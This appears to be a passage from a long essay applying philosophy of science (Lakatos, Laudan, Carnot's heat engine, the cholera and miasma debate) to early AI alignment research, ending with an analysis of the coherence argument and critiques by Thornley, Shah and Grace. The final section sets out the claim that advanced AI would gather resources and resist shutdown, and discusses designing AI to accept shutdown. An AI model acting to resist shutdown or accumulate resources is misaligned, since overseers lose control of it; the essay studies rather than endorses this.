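value = p × V(true) + (1 − p) × V(by-products) − cost

Suppose a long shot has a 0.1 probability of being true, a value of 100 if true, by-products worth 8 if false, and a cost of 5. Its score is 10 + 7.2 − 5 = 12.2. A safer idea with a probability of 0.5, a value of 20 if true, by-products worth 2 if false, and the same cost scores 10 + 1 − 5 = 6. A researcher who uses the formula will work on the long shot despite thinking it has a 90% chance of being false.

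The result depends heavily on the estimates. Each change in the table, made on its own, puts the long shot below the safer idea.

| Change to the long shot | New score |
|---|---|
| Probability of 0.03 instead of 0.1 | 5.8 |
| Value if true of 35 instead of 100 | 5.7 |
| By-products worth 1 instead of 8 | 5.9 |

In an established field, researchers could estimate the probability from how often similar ideas have worked out. They could estimate the by-products from earlier projects, as long as they left out results that would have come just as soon without the idea. They should also count the loss of other work that people gave up to pursue the idea. A new field has few similar ideas to compare, so the estimates rely mostly on the judgement of the people who proposed the idea or chose to work on it. They know its attractions better than anyone and have usually spent less time on its rivals.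 Nyrup warns that precise mathematics can hide how vague the estimates are.

By-products are especially easy to overstate, because almost any project teaches its participants something and a supporter can always add another lesson to the list. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi's phrase "productive mistakes" fairly describes some failed ideas, but somebody still has to show what the mistake produced. People can also be misled by how easy an idea is to work on. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues worry about "illusions of pursuitworthiness" in science that relies on deep learning, because the models are so quick and easy to use that scientists may overrate the ideas they apply them to. A tidy mathematical framework could plausibly have the same effect.

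When V(true) includes preventing a catastrophe, as it can in AI safety, a supporter may also be tempted to make it so large that even a tiny probability gives a huge score. This doesn't help in choosing between two rival ideas about how to prevent the same catastrophe, because the stakes are the same for both. That choice depends on which idea is more likely to be right and how much the work would help, and nobody knows those numbers.

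The formula also leaves out an outcome that Nyrup includes, in which researchers pursue a false idea and come to accept it. Suppose this has a 0.3 chance of happening if the long shot is false, and would do damage worth 30. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 30, or 8.1, which cuts the long shot's score from 12.2 to 4.1. The long shot is therefore the better choice only for researchers who can work on it without coming to believe it.

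### Ten researchers and two frames

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that it is rational for someone to pursue something if doing so serves a given set of goals, and they stress that the "someone" may be a person or a whole community. What is rational for a community can differ from what is rational for its members. For example, a community may have good reason to want three theories investigated, while each member does best to concentrate on one.

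Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that being part of a community makes it rational for a scientist to work on a theory with weaker support. He thought a lone scientist who wants true beliefs should pursue the better-supported theory, because working on a probably false one is likely to lead to more falsehoods. Nyrup disagrees, arguing that a reliable test of a false theory will probably show that it is false, which is worth knowing, and that a well-supported theory may leave little to discover. Kitcher seems to be wrong about the lone scientist, but his point about groups doesn't depend on that claim.

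In a small model, ten researchers face one problem and two rival frames. They give the first frame a 0.7 probability of being right and the second 0.3. Each person working on the right frame has a 0.2 chance of solving the problem, independently of the others, so the probability that at least one of n people on it succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. People working on the wrong frame never succeed.

If all ten work on the favourite, the chance of success is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.62. If seven work on the favourite and three on the rival, it is:

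0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.70

No other split does better. The tenth person on the favourite adds less than 0.02 to the group's probability of solving the problem, because if the favourite is right, one of the other nine would probably have solved it anyway. The first person on the rival adds 0.06. The three who work on the rival can still agree with the other seven that the favourite is more likely to be right.

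The best split depends on the size of the group. The first four researchers should all work on the favourite, and only the fifth does more good on the rival. It may therefore make sense for a very small field to concentrate on one frame, but not to keep doing so after it has grown. Few researchers worked on alignment in the 2000s, so the fact that most of them shared a frame is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it would be in a large field.

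It is less clear why anyone would choose to work on the rival. Kitcher suggests that a scientist might do it for the good of the community, or for the fame of solving a problem first. Fame isn't quite enough in this example. If everyone on the successful frame is equally likely to be first, the tenth person on the favourite has a 0.062 chance of winning, while a lone researcher on the rival has 0.060. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the figures would be 0.054 and 0.080, and someone on the favourite would have a selfish reason to switch. So personal ambition spreads researchers across two frames when they are fairly evenly matched, but may not when one is well ahead.

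The model also leaves out much. Its probabilities never change, whereas researchers in Kevin Zollman's network models revise their views as they see one another's results. The ten are also certain that one of the frames is right, because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1. If both frames are wrong, no way of dividing the ten between them will solve the problem, and somebody should be looking for a third.

### Judging past choices

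The long shot that scored 12.2 will turn out to be false nine times out of ten. That result wouldn't make the decision to pursue it any worse, though a critic could easily say the researcher should have known better. Likewise, a gambler who stakes the rent on one number at roulette has made a bad bet even if he wins. Duerr and Fischer also distinguish whether a pursuit was rational from whether it led to progress.

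A long series of results can show whether a person's estimates are accurate. If somebody gives each of twenty unrelated ideas a 0.1 chance and all of them fail, that could easily be bad luck, since it would happen about 12 per cent of the time. If a hundred such ideas all fail, the estimates were almost certainly too high. Early alignment research had two main pictures, which is far too few to judge anyone's estimates in this way.

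The historical record is also selective. If a hundred scientists each pursue a different long shot with a 10% chance of success, about ten will succeed, and later writers will mostly tell the stories of those ten. A reader who knows only these stories will conclude that defying the evidence usually succeeds. The example of Galileo has this weakness, because a test that would have excluded him might also have excluded many people who are now forgotten. We would need to know how many to judge the test. The preprints that Weinberg never read are also missing from the record.

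Selection can also bias people against a failed idea that becomes notorious. Critics remember the forecast that went wrong and forget that rival forecasts were no better, or that there were none.

Šešelja and colleagues say that someone reconstructing a past choice may use the methods and standards of the period, or may correct for biases in them, as long as the corrected standards serve goals that scientists of the time recognised. They also distinguish between a choice being rational given the best insights then available and the person having reached it rationally. Someone can make a reasonable choice for poor reasons, perhaps a friend's enthusiasm. Because the best available insights change, a choice that was reasonable one year may need a new defence a few years later.

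Some of the evidence about what people could have known about the sudden takeoff idea is still easy to find in the objections that commenters left under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. One commenter roughly described the systems of the 2020s. Nobody could have known that then, but anyone working on the idea could have taken the objections into account.

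## What false theories contributed in the history of science

Yudkowsky and others kept working on the idea of a sudden takeoff despite the objections. Scientists have often persisted in the same way, sometimes for a century, and historians know the outcome of many of those cases. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based his account of science on such cases.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Karl Popper held that scientists should propose bold theories and reject any that fail a test. Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, objected that this rule would condemn much of the best science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). For example, if the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus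 published his theory, but they had accepted the theory long before then.

Lakatos therefore proposed to judge whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the assumptions its scientists have decided not to give up. A protective belt of other assumptions surrounds the core, and scientists change these when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. To predict what they will see in the night sky from these laws, astronomers must add assumptions about the planets' positions and masses.

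Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines a Newtonian astronomer who never blames Newton's laws when a planet strays from its predicted path. The astronomer first suggests that a second, unseen planet is pulling on the first, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope finds nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer suggests that its instruments are faulty.

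Each step leads to a new prediction that somebody can check, even though the process looks like evasion. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts something new and at least some of the predictions come true. He calls it degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing. His favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia they explained why afterwards.

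A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for what to work on next. Newton began with one planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. This broke his own third law, which requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and let them pull on one another. According to Lakatos, Newton made hardly any of these changes in response to observations. He knew that his early models were false and roughly what would replace them.

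Omohundro's claim that almost every sufficiently powerful system will come to maximise expected utility can serve as a hard core in Lakatos's sense. If someone points to a system that doesn't, a supporter can reply that it isn't powerful enough yet. By Lakatos's standard, this reply is fair if it leads to a prediction, perhaps about how systems should change as they become more capable, but otherwise it only protects the claim.

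Much early alignment research was mathematical and predicted nothing, but Lakatos had a version of his test for such work too. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to explain how evidence supports scientific theories but, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap and his followers solved plenty of problems, but increasingly these were problems their own earlier attempts had created.

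### Prout's hypothesis

In 1815 William Prout, writing anonymously, claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an exception. In Lakatos's telling, Prout knew there were exceptions and blamed them on impure samples. But Lakatos admits in a footnote in *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978) that Prout actually denied there were any exceptions, and gave the weight of chlorine as exactly 36.

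Prout's supporters tried to purify the elements better, and showed that one established method after another was unreliable, but chlorine's atomic weight still didn't fit his hypothesis. The chemist Jean Stas gave up in 1860 and declared the hypothesis unfounded, while his colleague Marignac replied that the methods might still be at fault. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages of atoms with different weights, but his theories about how to separate those atoms failed.

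The answer came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and others who were studying radioactivity. They found that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in chemical reactions. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35, and the other 24 per cent a weight close to 37:

0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.48

Chemical purification could never have separated them. Prout's supporters and opponents had both assumed that it could separate any two pure elements.

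Lakatos rightly uses the case to show that a degenerating programme can recover, but he also says that the decisive step was a side result of a distant programme. Prout's supporters never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate atoms by weight. Their persistence did produce better purification methods, which Lakatos thinks would have justified the work even if Prout had been completely wrong. Prout was partly wrong, since other atoms are not simply clusters of hydrogen atoms and their weights are only close to whole numbers.

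### When to give up

Feyerabend argued that because a degenerating programme may always recover, Lakatos faced a dilemma about when scientists should abandon one. If Lakatos advises them to abandon degenerating programmes, he will end some that would have recovered. If he only describes how a programme is doing at the moment, he is like a police force that can call people criminals but can't arrest them. Lakatos chose only to describe. Feyerabend sent him drafts of the argument for about six years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos threatens in his surviving letters to demolish Feyerabend but gives no counter-argument. The entry, revised in June 2026, describes the problem as still open.

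In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, compared two research programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating by comparison. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren had scored far higher than their parents and grandparents, a difference that heredity could not explain. A funder who had ended the environmental research because of Urbach's judgement would have made a bad mistake. Any such judgement needs to be dated because it may change, as the changing verdict on recursive self-improvement also suggests.

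The dilemma is less troublesome for a community than for one scientist, because a community can move most of its researchers elsewhere and leave a few on the degenerating programme. A test of progress can be good enough to guide that division even if it is often wrong.

Lakatos accepted one objective reason for dropping a research programme, that a rival explains its past successes and predicts more. A young field may have no serious rival. Even where there is one, the comparison may be unfair, because a programme's progress depends partly on the talent and money behind it. In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos concedes that imaginative people will probably find new evidence for even the most "absurd" programme if they search hard enough, and that a brilliant school with rich backers might advance any fanciful programme.

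### Laudan's list

Even a progressive programme can be false. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve theories that were successful in their day, although their central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing real. Laudan was replying to the many philosophers who take success as a sign of truth because they think the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

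| Theory | What its supporters believed |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Solid, transparent spheres carry the planets round the Earth |
| Humoral medicine | Health depends on a balance of bodily fluids |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | Electrified bodies give off a fine matter that acts on things nearby |
| Catastrophist geology | A universal flood shaped the Earth's surface |
| Phlogiston | Burning things release a particular substance |
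| Caloric | Heat is a fluid |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heat is a kind of vibration |
| Vital force | A special force keeps living things alive |
| Electromagnetic ether | A medium filling space carries electric and magnetic effects |
| Optical ether | A medium filling space carries light |
| Circular inertia | A body left to itself can keep moving in a circle |
| Spontaneous generation | Living things can arise from non-living matter |

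Laudan also gave examples of theories that were about real things but did badly. Eighteenth-century atomic theory was so unsuccessful that most chemists abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents failed for about thirty years before geologists took up a modified version.

Some of the twelve cases are stronger than others. Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has worked well, for example by explaining many things and making correct predictions. He deliberately avoids a stricter standard because much of science would fail it. Humoral medicine may pass this looser standard, but it is hard to think of a surprising prediction it got right. The optical ether is a much better example. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in the ether, and his theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Experimenters looked for the spot and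 found it. Lakatos wanted this kind of success from a progressive programme.

### The search for working parts

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied to Laudan that a false theory owes its successes to certain parts, and that these parts are at least roughly true. Fresnel predicted the bright spot by calculating how waves reinforce and cancel one another. Physicists still use that calculation, though they no longer believe in the ether, because the calculation doesn't depend on it. Wimsatt's car mechanics rely on a similar idea. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes the search for these "success fueling" parts as one of the most prominent replies to Laudan, and presents new historical cases against that reply.

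Laudan had partly anticipated the reply. He argued that if tests support only some parts of a theory, then even a very successful theory may have false central claims that have never been tested. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to believe those claims, but much less of a problem for someone asking what the theory contributed, because later scientists can discard the claims and keep the results.

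Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford raised the more damaging objection that philosophers pick out the working parts only afterwards. They credit an old theory's success to the parts that resemble current science, so the parts they credit are bound to match the parts that survived, whatever happened. Scientists at the time often drew the line somewhere else. Laudan reports that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Chang studied the caloric theory of heat in detail and argued that some of its successful explanations did depend on the fluid that physicists later gave up.

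A fairer way to identify which parts of a theory contributed to its success is to check which premises an argument uses in its author's original version. The most famous argument in caloric theory is short enough to check this way.

### Carnot's heat engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*. He wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether another substance would do better than steam. He assumed that heat is caloric, a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. Water drives a waterwheel by falling to a lower level, and none of the water is used up. Carnot thought that caloric drives an engine in the same way, by passing from a hot body to a cold one without any being lost.

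Carnot's ideal engine is a gas in a cylinder with a piston. The gas starts in contact with a hot body, takes in heat and expands slowly at a constant temperature. The engineer then insulates the cylinder, and the gas expands further until it cools to the temperature of a cold body. Next the engineer compresses the gas in contact with the cold body, which absorbs the heat the gas gives off. Finally the engineer insulates the cylinder again and compresses the gas back to its starting temperature and volume. The gas pushes harder when hot, so it does more work expanding than the engineer does compressing it.

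The engine can also run backwards, because heat never flows between things at noticeably different temperatures. It then uses the same amount of work to carry the same heat from the cold body to the hot one.

To put Carnot's argument in modern units, suppose his engine produces 400 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat, and an inventor claims to get 500. The inventor can use 400 of those joules to run Carnot's engine backwards. On the caloric theory, the inventor's engine carries 1,000 joules of heat from the hot body to the cold one, and Carnot's carries 1,000 back. Both bodies end up as they were, with 100 joules of work left over. That would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible, so the inventor must be wrong. The same argument works for any substance and any design, so the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

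Carnot's argument assumes a reversible engine, the impossibility of perpetual motion and the conservation of heat. Conservation of heat is false. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, and physicists came to see that engines turn some of their heat into work, so less heat reaches the cold body than left the hot one. The inventor's engine therefore gives the cold body only 500 joules, and Carnot's reversed engine takes 600 from it. The hot body is unchanged, the cold body has lost 100 joules, and there are 100 joules of extra work. Energy is conserved, so the impossibility of creating energy from nothing no longer rules out the inventor's engine.

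William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, hesitated for some time over Joule's findings because he could not see how to reconcile them with Carnot's. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius replaced the false premise with two others, that energy is conserved and that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes too. If the inventor's engine needs only 800 joules of heat to produce 400 joules of work, that work can drive Carnot's engine backwards. The hot body then loses 800 joules and gains 1,000, while the cold body gains 400 and loses 600. The only result is that 200 joules have moved from cold to hot, which Clausius's second premise forbids. In 1851 Thomson used a different premise, that no engine can produce work just by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest thing around it. This rules out the inventor's first engine directly.

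Carnot had shown that there was a limit but had no general formula for it. Clausius and Thomson's work supplied one. When an ideal gas expands by a given ratio at a constant temperature, it takes in heat in proportion to its absolute temperature, which is measured in kelvins from absolute zero. In Carnot's cycle the ratio is the same at both temperatures, so the heat given to the cold body is T(cold)/T(hot) of the heat taken from the hot one. The engine turns the rest into work:

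maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

An engine working between 500 K and 300 K has a maximum efficiency of 1 − 300/500, so it can turn at most 40 per cent of the heat it takes in into work.

Psillos argued correctly that Carnot's theory did not depend on heat being a material substance, since the only thing the proof assumes about heat is that it is conserved. But heat is not conserved, and Carnot's proof fails without that assumption. Later proofs kept the reversible engine unchanged but had to add a stronger ban to the one on perpetual motion. Before 1850 nobody could have correctly sorted the theory into parts to keep and parts to discard, because the stronger ban was missing from it. Chang and Stanford's objection is therefore correct here, even though Carnot's limit on engine efficiency has survived for two centuries.

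The false theory also seems to have been generative. Someone who knew only that energy is conserved might expect a perfect engine to turn all its heat into work. Carnot's comparison with falling water gave him a reason to consider the cold body as well as the hot one. Without the theory, engineers would probably still have found the limit on an engine's efficiency, though perhaps much later.

Carnot didn't fully accept the caloric theory he used. He remarked in his book that its foundations needed careful examination. In private notes, which his brother published in 1878, after Carnot's death in 1832, he abandoned the theory and estimated how much work is equivalent to a unit of heat.

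### Miasma and cholera

In the 1840s, most British officials blamed cholera on miasma, foul air from rotting matter. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the campaign for sanitary reform, told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that "all smell is disease". His 1842 report on the living conditions of the labouring population called for drains, a constant supply of water and the removal of refuse. This was good advice, because cholera and typhoid spread through human excrement, and a campaign against bad smells also removed much of it.

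Good statistics supported the theory that foul air caused cholera. William Farr, who compiled the national figures on deaths, found that cholera killed fewer people in the parts of London higher above the Thames during the epidemic of 1848–49. He had expected this because he thought foul air was thickest near the river. The pattern was real, but people in low-lying districts also tended to drink dirtier water.

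Chadwick and his colleagues on the Metropolitan Commission of Sewers began replacing cesspools with drains and flushing the sewers into the Thames to get waste away from people's homes. They kept flushing during the epidemic. This was an obvious improvement to anyone who thought the smell was the danger. But several companies took drinking water from the river, so the flushing put more of the infection into people's water. About 14,000 Londoners died. Nobody can say how many of them the policy killed, because the river was already filthy.

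In 1849 the physician John Snow argued that cholera attacks the gut, so people probably swallow whatever causes it. He tested this in the next epidemic, in 1854, by counting the deaths in the first seven weeks among the customers of two water companies. Both supplied the same part of south London, often neighbouring houses. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream in 1852, away from the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still took its water from the river at Battersea. Neighbours breathed the same air, so the miasma theory gave no reason to expect more deaths among one company's customers than the other's.

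| Water company | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |

In 1854 John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in Soho, which killed more than 600 people, to a water pump in Broad Street. The parish authorities removed the pump's handle at his request, although the outbreak was already fading. A committee of the General Board of Health rejected his explanation in 1855, writing that "we see no reason to adopt this belief". It thought that if the pump had done any harm, some other organic impurity might have been responsible. This suggestion shielded the miasma theory from Snow's evidence, as the auxiliary hypotheses in Lakatos's "protective belt" do, even though people's lives depended on finding the right explanation.

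In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so bad that Parliament, which sits beside it, quickly agreed to pay for a new system of main sewers. Joseph Bazalgette designed them to carry the waste to the river well east of the city. Politicians wanted to get rid of the smell, but the sewers also kept the waste out of most of London's drinking water. The city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, killed more than 5,000 people, most of them in the East End, where the new system was not yet working. By then William Farr had accepted the view of John Snow, who died in 1858, that contaminated water spread cholera, and he blamed a local company for supplying it.

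The miasma theory probably did bring sanitary reform forward. Chadwick's report came out seven years before Snow's first pamphlet, and the main rival theory, that cholera passes directly from person to person, supported quarantine more than drains. The miasma theory deserves much less credit after 1849, because Snow also recommended good drainage, along with water free of sewage. Officials who listened to him could have had the theory's benefits without its most dangerous mistake.

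In hindsight, the useful part of miasma theory was its advice to keep human waste away from people. But an official in 1848 who tried to keep only the useful part would probably have kept the campaign against smells and continued flushing the sewers into the Thames. The flushing endangered Londoners who drank from the river, whether or not they believed the theory. Carnot's false premise did no comparable harm in the 26 years before Clausius replaced it, because nobody's safety depended on how much heat reached the cold body.

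## Does advanced AI maximise expected utility? The argument and the evidence

Carnot set out his proof clearly enough for later physicists to find the false premise and replace it. The case for treating advanced AI as an expected-utility maximiser also has the form of a proof, at least in outline. Alignment researchers call it the coherence argument:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about, and better in none.
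2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will therefore maximise expected utility.
4. An AI that maximises expected utility will pursue goals in the world, so it will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown.

### Four rules for preferences

The mathematics behind the argument comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their theorem concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives certain outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

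- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z doesn't change this. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water.
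- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Someone who prefers $100 to $1, and $1 to death, must accept some tiny risk of death to get the $100 instead of the $1.

There is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as an agent does if and only if the agent's preferences obey all four axioms.

To find an agent's utilities, we can give $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. We then look for a gamble that pays either $100 or nothing and that the agent likes exactly as much as a guaranteed $40. If the chance of winning is 0.6, then $40 has a utility of 0.6. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the agent's choices.

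The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a hospital administrator who only wants to save as many lives as possible. If he spends his budget well, an observer can find a price per life, perhaps $500,000, that fits his decisions, even if he refuses to think about such a price.

### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. Yudkowsky's example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, because they prefer each new topping to the one they have. They end up with the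 original slice and a penny less.

Philosophers call this a money pump. If the customer pays a penny for every swap, each circuit costs three cents. Starting with $10, they would have one cent left after 333 circuits. A customer with any consistent ranking of the toppings would not lose money this way.

The same thing can happen with inconsistent exchange rates. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with an orange and five apples, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less.

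Probabilities need to be consistent too. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 0.6 chance of landing heads and a 0.7 chance of landing tails. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it lands tails. It has then spent $1.30 on tickets that return $1 whichever way the coin lands.

Yudkowsky presents such cases as examples from a large family of "coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks a much more intelligent machine would still look coherent to people, because they could not spot its remaining mistakes.

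### The theorem that nobody proved

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for the coherence argument. He found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that obey the four axioms fit a utility function | Any link to dominated strategies |
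| Savage's theorem | Much the same, with probabilities that come from the agent's preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another result of this type | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms work like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
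| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out to derive the expected-utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness in the derivation.

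Completeness is not a trivial requirement, even though an agent with two options has to choose something, because the agent can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot you add a dollar to. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided after you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one breaks the completeness axiom.

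There is a money pump for such agents as well. Let A be the egg with $10, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and may accept B in exchange, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then exchange B for A−, which leaves it with the egg but without the $10. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the start.

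However, the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has traded the egg with $10 for the album, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album and loses nothing.

This rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which offers are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A, so the rule forbids B, which is worse than A, and leaves only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that planned ahead would have seen this and taken A.

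An agent that follows Thornley's rule is safe from every money pump for completeness, but no utility function fits its preferences. John Wentworth's earlier proposal, to trade only for something strictly better, works less well. Suppose an agent has the egg and can get the egg plus $10 only by first accepting the album. It will refuse the album, because the album isn't strictly better than the egg, and miss out on the $10.

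The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. His argument for completeness assumes that options an agent can no longer reach don't affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI must instead assume that advanced AI will actually ignore those options, and that such an AI has a good reason not to ignore them. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps. Thornley has since proposed giving AI such gaps so that it accepts shutdown.

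### What Thornley's critics answered

Several readers disliked the title. One compared it to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because Arrow's theorem, the best known, has assumptions. Thornley answered that people can use the name "coherence theorem" as they like, but on any definition either the theorems don't exist or they don't support the conclusion. He seems to be right, and the argument about the name doesn't affect his objection.

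The same reader asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful AI with incomplete preferences. Another reader suggested three: an AI for which comparing everything would take too much computation, one that copies the gaps in human values, and one that has learned in training to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. All three are plausible designs, though a developer might be able to charge more for a more decisive system.

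Another objection is that the rule requires memory and works only when an agent can refuse an offer, which it can't do when a hostile agent takes things by force. This is a fair limit on what Thornley has shown, but it doesn't repair the coherence argument, because none of the theorems in the table covers such hostile agents either.

One answer is that decision theory concerns only what an agent does. An agent that trades the egg and $10 for the album, then refuses to trade the album for the egg alone, appears to rank the album at least as high as the egg with $10. A copy of the agent that starts with the album might trade it for the egg alone, and would appear to have a different ranking. So each sequence of choices may fit some utility function, but nobody could have predicted which function from the agent's preferences.

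Thornley replies that the coherence argument is meant to predict behaviour, and that we can't use it to do so without specifying what the preferences are about. Imagine an agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting what it wants.

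### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah had already used the same freedom in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) to dispute the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals in the world. For any machine, we can list what it would do in every possible situation and define a utility function that gives 1 to any history in which it does exactly that and 0 to every other history. The machine maximises this function, whatever it does. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises expected utility in this sense, but it has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown.

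The same reasoning explains away apparent money pumps. A customer who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the original pizza may have wanted that exact series of pizzas. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back home but has not been exploited, because they wanted the holiday.

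Shah's construction is correct, so we learn nothing from the claim that an AI maximises expected utility until someone limits what the utility function can be about. Omohundro's chess robot has a limited goal, because its utility depends on winning games and not on which movements lead to a win. The theorem covers both that robot and the twitching one, so the limit has to come from outside the theorem.

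*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument but objects that it misses the cases that matter, where a utility function is a useful way to predict a system. In those cases, the system will usually look goal-directed. A utility function doesn't help predict the twitching robot, because writing down the function takes as long as listing the twitches.

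Other defenders expect training to supply the missing limit. Developers who use reinforcement learning often reward an AI for achieving a result, such as a program that works. An AI that goes in circles rarely achieves it, so this training should favour systems that pursue results. This is reasonable, but it depends on what developers reward and what a network learns from the reward, and no theorem about preferences can settle either question.

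### Coherence as a pressure

Grace thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose, because coherence may make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. She asks readers to imagine two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same, but the second couple will probably resolve the argument and drive off. An AI whose preferences conflict may likewise change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

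In another example, a digital assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that limits access to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave, plus morning classes they can't attend. If the assistant values money and gym access at inconsistent rates, both it and its makers have a reason to correct this, and a rival assistant without the fault would have an advantage.

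Grace also expects such corrections to make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose the number of blue balls an agent will trade for a red one varies between ten and fifteen. The agent will more likely settle on about twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will still want much the same things, but will waste less effort getting them.

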